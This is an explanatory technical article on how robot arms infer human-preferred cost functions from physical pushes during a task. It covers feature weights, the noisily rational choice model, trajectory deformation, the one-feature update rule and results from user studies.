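# Learning robot cost functions from human corrections, and what happens when the features are wrong

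## Cost functions, features and corrections

Learning from corrections is an area of robotics in which a robot infers how a person wants a task done from small changes the person makes to its motion. The person usually makes these changes by pushing, pulling or twisting the robot's arm while it is moving. In most methods, designers choose in advance a short list of measurable properties of a motion, such as a cup's height above a table, and the robot learns how much each property matters to the person. The robot can learn the wrong thing when the person cares about something not on the list.

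A standard example comes from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017). A robot arm moves a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, carrying it high above the tabletop. A person nearby sees that the mug would break if it slipped, and pushes the arm down. Under impedance control, the most common way of making an arm safe to touch, the arm behaves like a spring attached to its planned path. It yields to the push but rises back to the path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treated the push as evidence that the plan was probably wrong, along with the rule the robot used to choose it.

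### How a robot chooses a motion

That rule is a cost function, which gives every robot motion a number, with lower numbers being better. A motion is described by a trajectory, the sequence of positions the robot passes through while doing a task, usually written ξ (the Greek letter xi). Given a start, an end and a cost function, a program called a trajectory optimiser searches for the lowest-cost trajectory it can find, and a controller drives the motors to follow it. The optimiser compares trajectories only by cost, so if the cost function doesn't include height, paths that differ only in height are equally good. Many papers use a reward function instead, which is a cost function with the sign reversed.

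Learning a cost function is more useful to a robot than memorising the path a person pushed it into, because the cost function also applies in places where the person never pushed it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that a person pushes closer to one table. Once the robot has learned a new cost function from the push, it will also move closer to a second table further along.

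Writing the cost function by hand is hard in a home. Engineers can arrange a production line so that almost nothing unexpected happens. Robots outside the factory meet new situations and new combinations of tasks and constraints, which nobody can fully list in advance, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. In a home, the right behaviour also depends on who lives there. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that a designer may not know how users want the robot to treat their belongings. Losey and colleagues add that one person's preferences can change from task to task and from day to day. Asking the resident for numbers would not help much. Most people would recognise a bad path when they saw one, but few could say how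 many centimetres of extra height above the table are worth one centimetre more distance from a laptop.

### Demonstrations and corrections

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the planner's problem by starting from a person's behaviour and inferring a cost or reward function that would account for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. Part of their argument, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), was that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a rule for what to do in every state.

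The classical input is a demonstration, a complete example of the task that a person performs or guides. With a robot arm, the person usually sets the motors to cancel only the arm's own weight, then guides it by hand through the whole task. This is awkward with a seven-joint arm. Six joints are generally enough to put a gripper at a chosen point and angle, so the seventh allows many arm postures for the same gripper placement, and the person has to manage the elbow as well as the gripper. Emmerich, Nordmann and colleagues (2013), in *Assisted Gravity Compensation to Cope with the Complexity of Kinesthetic Teaching*, ran a field study with 48 industrial workers and concluded that standard hand-guiding of such an arm was too complex for non-experts. The workers did better when a controller managed the arm's posture while they guided the gripper.

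A more recent experiment complicates the explanation. Bilal, Chacon and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Robot Degree of Redundancy on Learning from Demonstration*, asked 24 novices to teach a seven-joint arm to press two buttons on a box and to insert a block into a hole. Participants who began with all the joints free failed on about 22 percent of their attempts at the buttons and 20 percent at the block. Those who had first practised with one wrist joint locked failed on only about 3 and 9 percent once it was free again. But teaching was harder while the joint was locked, with demonstrations taking about 26 seconds longer for the buttons and 33 seconds longer for the block. The number of joints alone therefore cannot explain all of the difficulty. An extra joint gives the teacher more to control, but it also gives the arm another way around an obstacle.

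A correction is a brief human change to a motion the robot is already carrying out. It requires much less of the person than a full demonstration, because they only have to improve the motion slightly, not produce the best one. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) found that users of many-jointed arms find such incremental improvements more intuitive than full demonstrations.

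A push gives the robot less information than a demonstration, which covers every moment of the task. The push shifts one point along the path, and the robot has to extend that shift to the rest of the motion. Zhang and Dragan (2019), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, treat this as a problem of extrapolating from very little information. The corrected motion also may not be the person's ideal. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, treat it as an acceptable recovery that is better than what the robot was about to do. They therefore turned 876 corrections from 120 people into comparisons between pieces of robot behaviour, without assuming that any piece was optimal.

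The moment a person steps in also carries some information, although most earlier methods used only the place and direction of the push. In Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald's *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), timing helped a model infer, from the first moments of a correction, where the person was taking the gripper. It helped little when the model refined that estimate using the point where the person let go.

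### Features and the linear cost

To learn a cost function from so little information, a method must consider only a restricted set of candidates, usually ones defined in terms of features. A feature is a measurable aspect of a motion that a person may care about. It has a value at each point of a trajectory, and the sum of these values is the feature total, Φ (capital phi). For an arm carrying a cup, Bobu and colleagues (2020) used the squared speed, the distance from the table, and how far the cup extends into a sphere around a laptop, which is zero when the cup is outside the sphere.

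The cost is a weighted sum of the feature totals:

C(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The feature weights θ (theta) set how much each total counts. The planner then finds the trajectory that minimizes θ·Φ(ξ). The cost is linear in the totals, but a single feature can still be a complicated function of position, as the laptop feature is.

Suppose a robot arm can carry a mug to the table by a high route or a low one, each with five points. The cost has two features, the mug's height above the table and its depth inside the zone around the laptop, both measured in units of ten centimetres.

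| | High route | Low route |
|---|---|---|
| Height at the five points | 4, 5, 5, 4, 0 | 4, 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Height total Φ₁ | 18 | 8 |
| Depth inside the laptop zone | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 3, 1, 0 |
| Laptop total Φ₂ | 1 | 6 |
| Cost with θ = (1, 1) | 19 | **14** |
| Cost with θ = (1, 3) | **21** | 26 |

With equal weights, the low route has the lower cost. When the laptop weight is three times the height weight, the high route has the lower cost, although neither route has changed. The two routes have equal costs when the laptop weight is exactly twice the height weight.

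The example also shows why behaviour seldom determines the weights uniquely. If a person picks the low route, any laptop weight from zero to twice the height weight fits the choice. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises, Pieter Abbeel and Ng proved in 2004 that, for a linear reward, matching an expert's expected feature totals is enough to imitate the expert but does not identify a unique θ.

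### Allowing for imperfect choices

People do not always pick the option with the lowest cost. A hand slips, or the arm is heavier than it looked. Most work on corrections allows for this with the noisily rational model, which assumes that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, but not always the best one:

P(choice) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

To turn these quantities into probabilities, one divides each by the sum over all the options. The number β (beta) sets how strongly cost governs the choice. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always chooses the cheapest option. For the two routes above, with θ = (1, 1) and costs of 14 and 19, the model gives:

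| β | Probability of the low route | Probability of the high route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The robot uses the same formula to infer the weights from the person's choice. Suppose it initially considers θ = (1, 1) and the laptop-heavy θ = (1, 3) equally likely, and the person picks the low route. At β = 0.5, that choice has a probability of 92 percent under equal weights and 8 percent under the laptop-heavy ones, so the robot should now assign equal weights a probability of 92 percent. At β = 0.1 the same choice would justify only 62 percent, and at β = 0 it would leave the two candidates equally likely.

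Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so β can be interpreted only when the scale of the weights is fixed. Bobu and colleagues (2020) therefore hold the length of the weight vector θ at 1 when they estimate β from a person's input. They treat the estimate as a measure of confidence, meaning how closely the input fits the robot's cost functions.

The exponential form is a modelling choice. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify it by deriving it for a person whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best and otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin means a lower β. They also show that one formula can cover several kinds of input, provided the robot has the right set of options. For a comparison, the options are the two motions shown. For a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the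 person could have shown, and for a correction, all the pushes the person could have made, each translated into a trajectory. The robot never observes the options for demonstrations and corrections, so it has to assume them, and a wrong assumption can spoil the inference. A real arm also has too many possible trajectories to add up the costs of them all, so Bobu and colleagues (2020) used a sample of 1,500 for demonstrations.

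### Why the lists of features are short

In the limit of very high β, each choice becomes an inequality on the weights. A correction from the high route to the low one implies θ·Φ(low) ≤ θ·Φ(high), which here means that the laptop weight is at most twice the height weight. A demonstration yields many such inequalities rather than one, because the person's action at every state along it has to be at least as good as each alternative.

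Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared demonstrations with corrections in a small simulated decision problem. With five pieces of each type of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible weights further than corrections did. With unlimited feedback, corrections narrowed it further. The five-piece result is the relevant one for a household robot, because nobody will push its arm thousands of times.

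Even a clear push leaves some questions about the cost function open. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug. Every corrected path still ends at the goal, so a correction cannot rule out the idea that reaching the goal is bad. A demonstration can, because the person could have led the robot somewhere else.

The robot also has little time to learn. The tasks in the 2017 experiments of Bajcsy and colleagues lasted 15 seconds, and the arm had to change its behaviour before the task ended. With a linear cost, it can do so by comparing the feature totals of two trajectories and shifting the weights accordingly. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) say in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* that such methods use a linear function of a few hand-made features because they must update during the task from very little input.

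Three features leave two unknown ratios between weights. The same paper uses 27 raw numbers for the positions of the arm's joints and the objects around it, and more for the gripper's orientation. Even a small neural network that reads only the 27 positions, with two layers of 64 units, has about 6,000 adjustable parameters. A handful of pushes can provide useful information about two ratios, but would leave the network's parameters almost entirely undetermined.

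### Wrong weights and missing features

A short list of features works only if it contains what the person cares about. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follows the usual convention that the robot knows the relevant features from earlier training and only has to adjust their weights to the task. Under this convention, the only possible error is wrong weights on the right features. The robot in the example may start with θ = (1, 3) when the person's preferences correspond to (1, 1). Its behaviour is wrong, but correct weights exist, and further corrections can bring the robot's weights towards them.

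A feature set is misspecified when no choice of weights can express what the person wants. Suppose the person wants the mug upright, but the robot measures only height and distance from the laptop. If the robot follows the low route once with the mug level and once with it tipped far enough to spill, both motions have feature totals of 8 and 6, so every θ gives them the same cost. The person firmly prefers the level motion, but no number of corrections can teach the robot that preference until it has a feature for tilt.

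A missing feature can be a different function of a quantity the robot already uses. For example, someone may want the mug about 20 centimetres above the table, low enough to be safe and high enough to clear the dishes. If height is the only feature, a positive weight favours the lowest possible path and a negative weight favours the highest, and neither matches this preference. The robot needs another feature, such as the distance from a height of 20 centimetres.

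Longer feature lists and more flexible models make such gaps rarer. Bobu and colleagues (2020) argue that these measures cannot close every gap, because any model may fail to capture the reason behind some human action, and a model that keeps growing to fit each new input risks overfitting the latest one. Bobu and colleagues (2021) go further and say that listing everything users might care about is impossible for real tasks.

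It can be hard to tell a missing feature from a wrong weight after a single push. A person who twists the gripper to level the mug may also lower it by a few centimetres. If the robot measures height but not tilt, it detects only that the mug is lower. A method that responds to every push by adjusting weights will then raise the weight on height, which the person did not want to change.

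## Turning a push on the robot arm into a new cost function

Before 2017, robots that learned a cost function from corrections generally didn't use it until the next time they did the task. Other controllers reacted immediately to a push but learned nothing from it. Bajcsy and colleagues (2017) combined learning with immediate reaction. In their method, a push changes the cost function's weights while the arm is still moving, so the robot does the rest of the task differently.

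### Yielding without learning

The older controllers reacted in several ways. Some made the robot stop, go slack or re-time its motion when it detected a collision. Others let the person and the robot share control of the movement. Impedance control produces its spring-like behaviour by computing the motor torques from the gap between the arm and its plan:

torque = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned velocity − actual velocity)

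The stiffness K acts as the spring, and the damping B keeps the arm from bouncing. If the stiffness at the gripper is 100 newtons per metre, holding a mug 20 centimetres below its planned path takes a steady 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag.

Bajcsy and colleagues kept the spring but let the push change the plan. They describe the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can measure its joint positions and velocities, but only the person knows the true weights θ. At each moment the robot applies torques to its joints, the person may add torques u, and the arm moves according to the sum. The cost of that moment is

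θ·φ + λ‖u‖²

where φ stands for the current feature values and λ is a positive number that makes human effort costly. An ideal solution would do the task the way the person wants while sparing them as much pushing as possible.

The pushes are the robot's only evidence about θ. Bajcsy and colleagues interpret them with the noisily rational model, in which the relevant cost is the cost of everything after the push, assuming the robot behaves ideally from then on. Losey and colleagues (2021), who give a fuller derivation, point out that a robot could instead assume that all pushes are equally probable whatever θ is. Impedance control amounts to this assumption. A push then provides no information about θ, so the robot has no reason to change its plan.

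An exact solution takes far too long to compute. A seven-joint arm has seven positions and seven velocities, all continuous, and each feature adds an unknown weight. Losey and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which solvers could not exactly solve a toy problem with only four state variables within one second. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore made a series of approximations.

### Planning with a single best estimate

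Losey and colleagues begin by assuming that the robot will know the true weights at the next moment, an approximation called QMDP. This separates learning from planning. The robot updates its beliefs about θ, then acts as if no further information were coming. It therefore never experiments, whereas a robot that solved the full problem might choose a path partly to find out whether the person minds the mug passing over a laptop. The QMDP robot also never plans on being pushed, which the researchers consider desirable because a robot should not count on a person to move it.

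The next approximation replaces the robot's probability distribution over θ with its single most probable value, so the robot no longer tracks how sure it is. In an example from *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018), a person pushes a cup of coffee away from a laptop near a table. The robot learns to avoid both, although the person may be happy for it to cross the table. With only a single estimate, it treats the two lessons as equally certain. Losey and O'Malley instead use a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate together with its uncertainty. Their robot can be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table, and can then either seek a correction that would resolve its uncertainty or avoid the table to be safe.

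Even with θ fixed at one value, the robot cannot compute the best action for every position the arm might reach. Instead, it plans one trajectory and follows it under impedance control. If a push moves the arm off the path, the controller pulls it back like a spring, whether or not that is the best way to continue.

When the weights change, the robot replans the whole trajectory, including the part it has already completed. Losey and colleagues explain that this preserves the feedback a person gets through touch. If every new plan began at the arm's current position, the spring would never resist, and the person could not feel where the robot planned to go or whether it needed another push.

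### Turning a push into a deformed trajectory

A push is a set of torques at one instant, but the cost function compares whole trajectories. The robot therefore guesses the whole motion the person wanted. This guess is the deformed trajectory:

ξH = ξR + μA⁻¹U

Here ξR is the robot's planned trajectory. U contains the person's push at the current point and zero at every other point. The number μ sets how far a given push moves the trajectory, and the matrix A determines how the shift spreads to neighbouring points.

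A depends on how the distance between two trajectories is measured. If the measure treats each point separately, the push moves only the point where it occurs and leaves a spike in the path. If the measure also compares each point's shift with its neighbours' shifts, a spike counts as a large change, so the neighbours move too. The path then behaves like an elastic band with its start and end fixed.

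Suppose a robot carries a mug between two fixed points 0.6 metres above the table and measures its height at five points in between, for a total of 3.0 metres. A person pushes down at the middle point, and μ is set so that this point moves 0.2 metres. With an A that compares velocities, the shift shrinks evenly towards both ends, so the five points move down by about 0.07, 0.13, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 metres. The total falls to 2.4 metres. If only the middle point had moved, the total would have fallen to 2.8 metres, and the robot would have learned a third as much from the same push.

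*Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017) introduced the idea of deforming a path. When a person pushed the robot, the next stretch of its path shifted in the direction of the push. The new stretch had little jerk, meaning few abrupt changes in acceleration, because natural human reaching movements are smooth in this way. In experiments on a haptic device, which lets a person feel forces through a handle, users pushed with less force and performed better than with impedance control alone. But the robot had no cost function to update, so it returned to its original path after a fixed interval.

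Losey and colleagues later compared deforming with learning in a simulation where a person wanted the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop. The robot that learned from the deformed trajectory avoided the laptop without help after four corrections. The robot that only adopted each deformed trajectory as its new plan needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

This step is weak because the designers choose the shape of the deformation. Someone who pushes the mug down briefly to clear a lamp produces the same deformed trajectory as someone who wants it low throughout. *Movement Primitives via Optimization* (Dragan, Muelling and colleagues, 2015) had already shown that a robot could learn from a user how to adapt a motion, instead of using one fixed distance measure. Bajcsy and colleagues left such learning for future work. They also acknowledge that preferences about the timing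 of a motion would require a different inference method.

### Deriving the update rule

The robot now has two trajectories to compare. Written in terms of cost, the noisily rational model becomes:

P(ξH | ξR, θ) ∝ exp(−θ·Φ(ξH) − λ‖ξH − ξR‖²)

The person probably wants a motion that has a low cost and takes little effort to reach from the current plan. Turning this into a probability requires a sum over every trajectory the person could have wanted. The sum depends on θ, so the robot cannot ignore it, but it is too large to compute during the task.

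Bajcsy and colleagues used Laplace's method, which estimates such a sum from the region around one point, here the current plan ξR. The result is:

P(ξH | ξR, θ) ≈ exp(−θ·(Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)) − λ‖ξH − ξR‖²)

The approximation makes a comparison with only one trajectory instead of all possible trajectories, so it loses the information in how gently a person pushes. In the full model, a slight downward push is evidence against a very large weight on height, because a person with such a strong preference would have pushed further. In the approximation, increasing the weight always improves the fit to a downward push, however large the weight already is.

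The robot's prior belief sets the limit. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the true weights are probably close to the initial ones, with a bell-shaped distribution whose width depends on a positive number α. They also assume that, given θ, each push is independent of the others. For a single push, the most probable weights are then the ones that minimise

θ·(Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR)) + ‖θ − θold‖² / 2α

The effort term has dropped out because it does not depend on θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

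θnew = θold − α(Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR))

If the person's push lowers a feature's total, that feature's weight goes up, and if the push raises the total, the weight goes down. The learning rate α scales this change. In the mug example, α = 0.5 and the push lowers the height total from 3.0 to 2.4, so the weight on height rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

The robot then replans with the new weight. Suppose its height weight started at zero and it also has a smoothness feature with a fixed weight of 7.5. The smoothness feature is the sum of the squared height changes between neighbouring points. The table shows the mug's height in metres at the five points.

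| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Height total | Height weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Deformed trajectory | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 2.40 | – |
| Plan after one push | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 2.65 | 0.3 |
| Plan after a second, equal push | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.6 |

After the first push, the robot's new plan carries the mug lower at all five points, but not as low as the deformed trajectory, and along a flatter curve. A second push of the same strength again lowers the height total by 0.6, so it adds another 0.3 to the weight. Pushes of equal strength always add the same amount in this example, however many came before, so the weight keeps rising until the person stops pushing.

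If α is too small, the person has to push repeatedly, and if it is too large, one push sends the mug down to the tabletop. The rule changes every weight whose feature total the push altered, although a later version updates only one. The original rule also doesn't check whether any weights could explain the push well. Bobu and colleagues (2020) addressed this by scaling the update with the robot's confidence.

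Losey and colleagues measured some of the accuracy lost to these approximations. They simulated a robot moving in a plane and allowed θ only two values, which made it feasible to compute the QMDP solution with a full probability distribution. When the simulated person pushed as the noisily rational model predicts, the regret (the extra cost compared with ideal behaviour) was 0.55 for the QMDP solution and 0.62 for the fast rule on a normalised scale. The fast rule was therefore only slightly worse, and it is much faster to compute. But neither robot could experiment to learn more about the person's preferences, so the comparison does not measure how much performance is lost by ruling out such experiments.

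### Maximum margin planning and coactive learning

Two earlier lines of work had produced nearly the same update rule while starting from different problems. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted outdoor robots to plan routes the way a human expert would. The expert supplies a good path across a map, and the method looks for weights that give this path a lower cost than every alternative by a margin. The margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the expert's path, for example by passing through more map cells that the expert avoided.

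At each step, the planner finds the strongest competitor, which is the path with the lowest cost after subtracting its margin. The method then compares the feature totals of the two paths and shifts the weights to lower the cost of the expert's path relative to the competitor's. It also pulls all the weights slightly towards zero. Without the margin, the strongest competitor is the robot's current plan. If the deformed trajectory also replaces the expert's path, the comparison of feature totals is the same as in Bajcsy and colleagues' rule.

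Dropping the margin weakens the requirement. Ratliff and colleagues required the expert's path to have a lower cost than every alternative, and a much lower cost than the very bad ones. Bajcsy and colleagues' rule only lowers the cost of the corrected motion relative to the current plan. The weaker requirement is reasonable when the corrected motion is only a guess based on one push.

*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* uses coactive learning, in which the robot proposes a motion and the user, who need not be an expert, returns a slightly better one. Users first watched the proposed motions in a simulator. They could then pick a better motion from a ranked list on a touch screen, move the real arm to correct one point on the path while its motors compensated for gravity, or drag that point on a computer display. The robot then adjusted its feature weights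 by the difference in feature totals between the two motions. Bajcsy and colleagues' rule would be the same if the deformed trajectory changed only one point on the path.

The coactive method comes with a guarantee about average regret, which here means how far the robot's proposals fall short of the best possible motions, according to the user's own preferences. After T rounds of feedback, the average regret is at most

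constant / (f√T) + (average shortfall) / f

The fraction f describes how helpful the feedback is. If f is 0.2, each correction is expected to close at least a fifth of the gap between the proposed motion and the best one. The shortfall measures how far the feedback falls below this standard. With no shortfall, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. But if users keep making unhelpful corrections, the second term does not shrink to zero.

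The proof also assumes that the user's preferences are a weighted sum of the robot's features. If a feature is missing, the correct weights the proof refers to do not exist, and the guarantee no longer applies. The coactive system reduced that risk by using many more features than the robot of Bajcsy and colleagues. It had 75 for the arm, the carried object and its surroundings, plus others for combinations of object properties, such as a liquid near something electronic.

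The experiments also showed that learning suffered when a small improvement was treated as the best possible motion. The researchers compared the coactive method with an online version of maximum margin planning that treated every piece of feedback as an optimal demonstration. They scored each method's top-ranked motion against expert ratings, with 1 as the best possible score. In grocery checkout tasks, the coactive method averaged 0.89 and the maximum margin version 0.45. In household tasks, the scores were 0.85 and 0.54. The maximum margin version retrained on all past feedback each time, so imperfect and contradictory examples accumulated.

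Five undergraduates then trained a real two-armed robot called Baxter on ten checkout tasks. They needed about three choices from the ranked list and two corrections by hand per task, and averaged 5.5 minutes on each. That is practical for training a robot in advance, but much too slow for correcting one that is already carrying a mug to the table.

### Testing the method with people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested their rule on a JACO2, a seven-joint arm, with ten participants from the University of California, Berkeley. All had technical backgrounds, but none had worked with this robot before. After a practice task, each participant corrected the arm in three tasks:

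- keeping a cup upright that the robot would otherwise tilt
- bringing a cup closer to the table
- moving a cup around a laptop instead of over it

Each participant did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control, and the researchers varied which came first. Impedance control used the same system with the weight update turned off, so any difference between the two conditions came from learning.

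The researchers gave the robot two features for each task, its velocity and the one feature that the participant had to correct. The robot needed only one adjustable weight, so it had to work out how much to change that weight but not which feature a push was meant to correct. The researchers set the true objective themselves because they could not observe each person's preferences. They showed participants the original and the desired trajectory, and asked them to get the robot to follow the desired one with as little pushing as possible.

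Learning significantly reduced the participants' total effort, the time they spent pushing and the cost of the resulting motion (p < 0.0001 for all three). The F-value, which compares the difference between conditions with the remaining variation in the data, was 86.29 for effort, 75.52 for time and 21.85 for task cost. The participants also noticed the difference, as their average ratings on a seven-point scale show. Higher ratings are better, so a higher rating for effort means the robot took less work to correct.

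| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the participant wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked as a collaborator | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The researchers had also expected people to find the learning robot more predictable, but participants did not. Their ratings of how easy it was to anticipate differed only slightly, well within chance (p = 0.82), and their ratings of how surprising its responses were did not differ significantly either. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode". A robot under impedance control may do the wrong thing, but it does so consistently. Pushing the learning robot changes a weight that the person cannot see, and the effect appears only in the new path.

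The results are good evidence that a robot can learn how much weight to give a known feature from a few pushes during a task, but weaker evidence about ordinary use. Participants were reproducing a path they had just seen, and the comparison robot could not learn at all, so a large difference was likely. The measure of task cost also included only the feature that needed correcting, so a participant who levelled the cup while dragging it towards the laptop would have scored as well as one who only levelled it.

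## Working out which part of a correction was meant

A robot with two or more adjustable weights has to decide which feature a push was meant to change. The robot in the 2017 experiments had only one weight to adjust, so it never faced this problem. Someone who presses a cup down towards the table will usually tilt it a little too, because it is hard to move the gripper of a seven-joint arm in exactly one direction. Even if the robot has features for both height and tilt, it can't tell from the feature totals which change was accidental.

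The 2017 rule updates the weight of every feature whose total changed. Suppose all features run from 0 to 1 and the learning rate α is 0.5. A push lowers the height total by 0.30 and raises the tilt total by 0.10. The rule raises the height weight by 0.15, as the person wanted, but it also lowers the tilt weight by 0.05. The robot's next plan may then tilt the cup further, and the person has to push again to correct it. Unintended learning is this kind of change in the weights of features the person did not mean to correct.

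### Updating one feature at a time

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018). Their robot assumes that each push is meant to change a single feature. The person can still correct several features during a task, using a separate push for each.

Losey and colleagues give the full derivation. It starts from how the feature totals would change if the person corrected the robot perfectly. The robot's plan is the best one for its current weights, so a small change in the weight of feature i would change the plan, and with it possibly all the totals. The pattern of these changes is

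Jᵢ = ∂Φ(ξR) / ∂θᵢ

A perfect correction of feature i would change the totals in the proportions given by Jᵢ. Real corrections only come near this, so the researchers assign a probability to the observed change, ΔΦ = Φ(ξH) − Φ(ξR):

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

The robot picks the feature that makes the observed change most probable. But computing Jᵢ takes too long while the arm is moving. The researchers therefore assume that changing a weight mainly affects the total of its own feature. The choice then reduces to the feature whose total changed most, and the robot updates only that weight:

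θᵢ,new = θᵢ,old − α(Φᵢ(ξH) − Φᵢ(ξR))

In the cup example, the height weight rises by 0.15 and the tilt weight does not change. Comparing changes across features makes sense only if the features share a scale, so the researchers normalise them to be equally sensitive.

The shortcut can pick the wrong feature when two features are linked. For example, pressing a mug down beside a laptop also moves it deeper into the zone around the laptop. The full formula would treat this as part of an ordinary height correction. The shortcut doesn't account for the link, so if the laptop total changed more than the height total, the robot would lower its laptop weight and learn nothing about height.

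Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation where a person wanted the robot to carry coffee closer to the table and had no preference about the cup's distance from their body. When the simulated person corrected the robot perfectly, both rules produced the same behaviour. The researchers then added random errors that tended to pull the cup towards the person. Over 100 simulations, the person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated all the weights, and 3.56 when it updated only one. The robot that updated all the weights had started to learn a preference about distance from the body, which the person then had to correct.

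Twelve people from the University of California, Berkeley, took part in the user study, which again used a JACO2 arm. The robot had features for trajectory length, distance from the table and cup angle. In one task it carried the cup too high but at the right angle, and in the other both the height and the angle were wrong. The participants knew which features the robot had and which of the two rules it was using, but nobody told them to correct one thing at a time.

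| | Only height wrong | Height and cup angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One at a time better |
| Cup angle in the final learned motion | One at a time better | One at a time better |
| Height in the final learned motion | All at once better | One at a time better |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |
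| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the simpler task, updating only one feature protected the cup angle, which was right from the start, but left the height further from its target than updating all features did (p < 0.001). Losey and colleagues don't settle why. One likely reason is that when a push turned the cup more than it lowered it, the one-feature rule left the height weight unchanged, whereas the all-features rule would have moved it in the right direction.

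Participants rated the one-feature robot as better at updating what they meant to change (p = 0.031) and less likely to make changes that needed undoing (p < 0.01). But they did not feel more successful at teaching it, and the robot's motions were about equally good under both rules. So the saving in effort seen in simulation did not appear with real people. The evidence supports using the one-feature rule to get better weights when several are wrong. When only one weight is wrong, updating all of them does about as well, and sometimes better.

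### Extrapolating the push and tracking uncertainty

Which feature changed most also depends on how far the robot spreads the push along its path. Suppose someone lowers the mug well before it reaches the laptop. If only the touched point moves, only the height total changes. If the whole path shifts, the later part may dip into the laptop zone and raise the laptop total, although the person never pushed the mug there. Zhang and Dragan treated the spread as a function approximation problem, in which different families of functions give different guesses about the other points. In their simulations and user study, functions that tie neighbouring points together tended to match people's intentions better than ones that treat each point separately, particularly when there was little clutter around the arm. The robot could then learn a more accurate cost function. A wide shift is riskier in a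 crowded scene because it can carry the path past objects the person wasn't thinking about.

Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter can limit accidental changes less abruptly than a rule that freezes all weights but one. The variance of each estimate, which measures its uncertainty, decides how far new evidence moves it. For a single weight, the fraction of the way it moves is

gain = variance / (variance + noise)

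With a starting variance and a noise level of 1, the first piece of evidence moves the weight halfway towards the value it suggests. The variance then falls to a half, so the next piece moves the weight a third of the way, and the one after that a quarter. A weight that the person has already corrected several times therefore hardly moves when a later push affects it by accident. Losey and O'Malley found that the robot learned faster when it tracked and used its uncertainty. However, a weight that was right from the start, and that nobody has corrected, keeps its large variance, so an accidental push can still move it a lot unless the designers set the variance low in advance.

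### Judging a sequence of corrections together

People sometimes knowingly cause a side effect with one push and undo it with the next. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) describe two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. A person wants to move the bag elsewhere without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the right place but pulls the bag out of shape. The next push brings the other arm along and restores the bag's shape.

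A robot that interprets each push separately will infer from the first one that the bag's shape doesn't matter. Updating one feature at a time would not reliably help, since the bag's shape may be the feature that changed most. If the robot instead waits until the person has finished and looks only at the final trajectory, it can't improve during the task. That trajectory may also still have the bag in good shape along one stretch and in the right place along another, but not both along its whole length.

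Li and colleagues score the corrections as a group. Each push deforms the trajectory left by the push before it. With the sign reversed from rewards to costs, the score for K corrections is

D(θ) = Σ δᴷ⁻ᵏ θ·Φ(ξₖ) + λ Σ ‖aₖ‖²

where ξₖ is the trajectory after push number k, aₖ is the push itself, and δ reduces the influence of earlier trajectories. The score includes the intermediate trajectories because people are unlikely to crush the groceries on the way to a better result. It includes effort because people avoid pushes they don't need.

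A low score alone says little, since some weights make every motion look cheap. The robot therefore compares D(θ) with the lowest score that any K pushes could have reached under the same weights:

P(corrections | θ) ≈ exp(D_best(θ) − D(θ))

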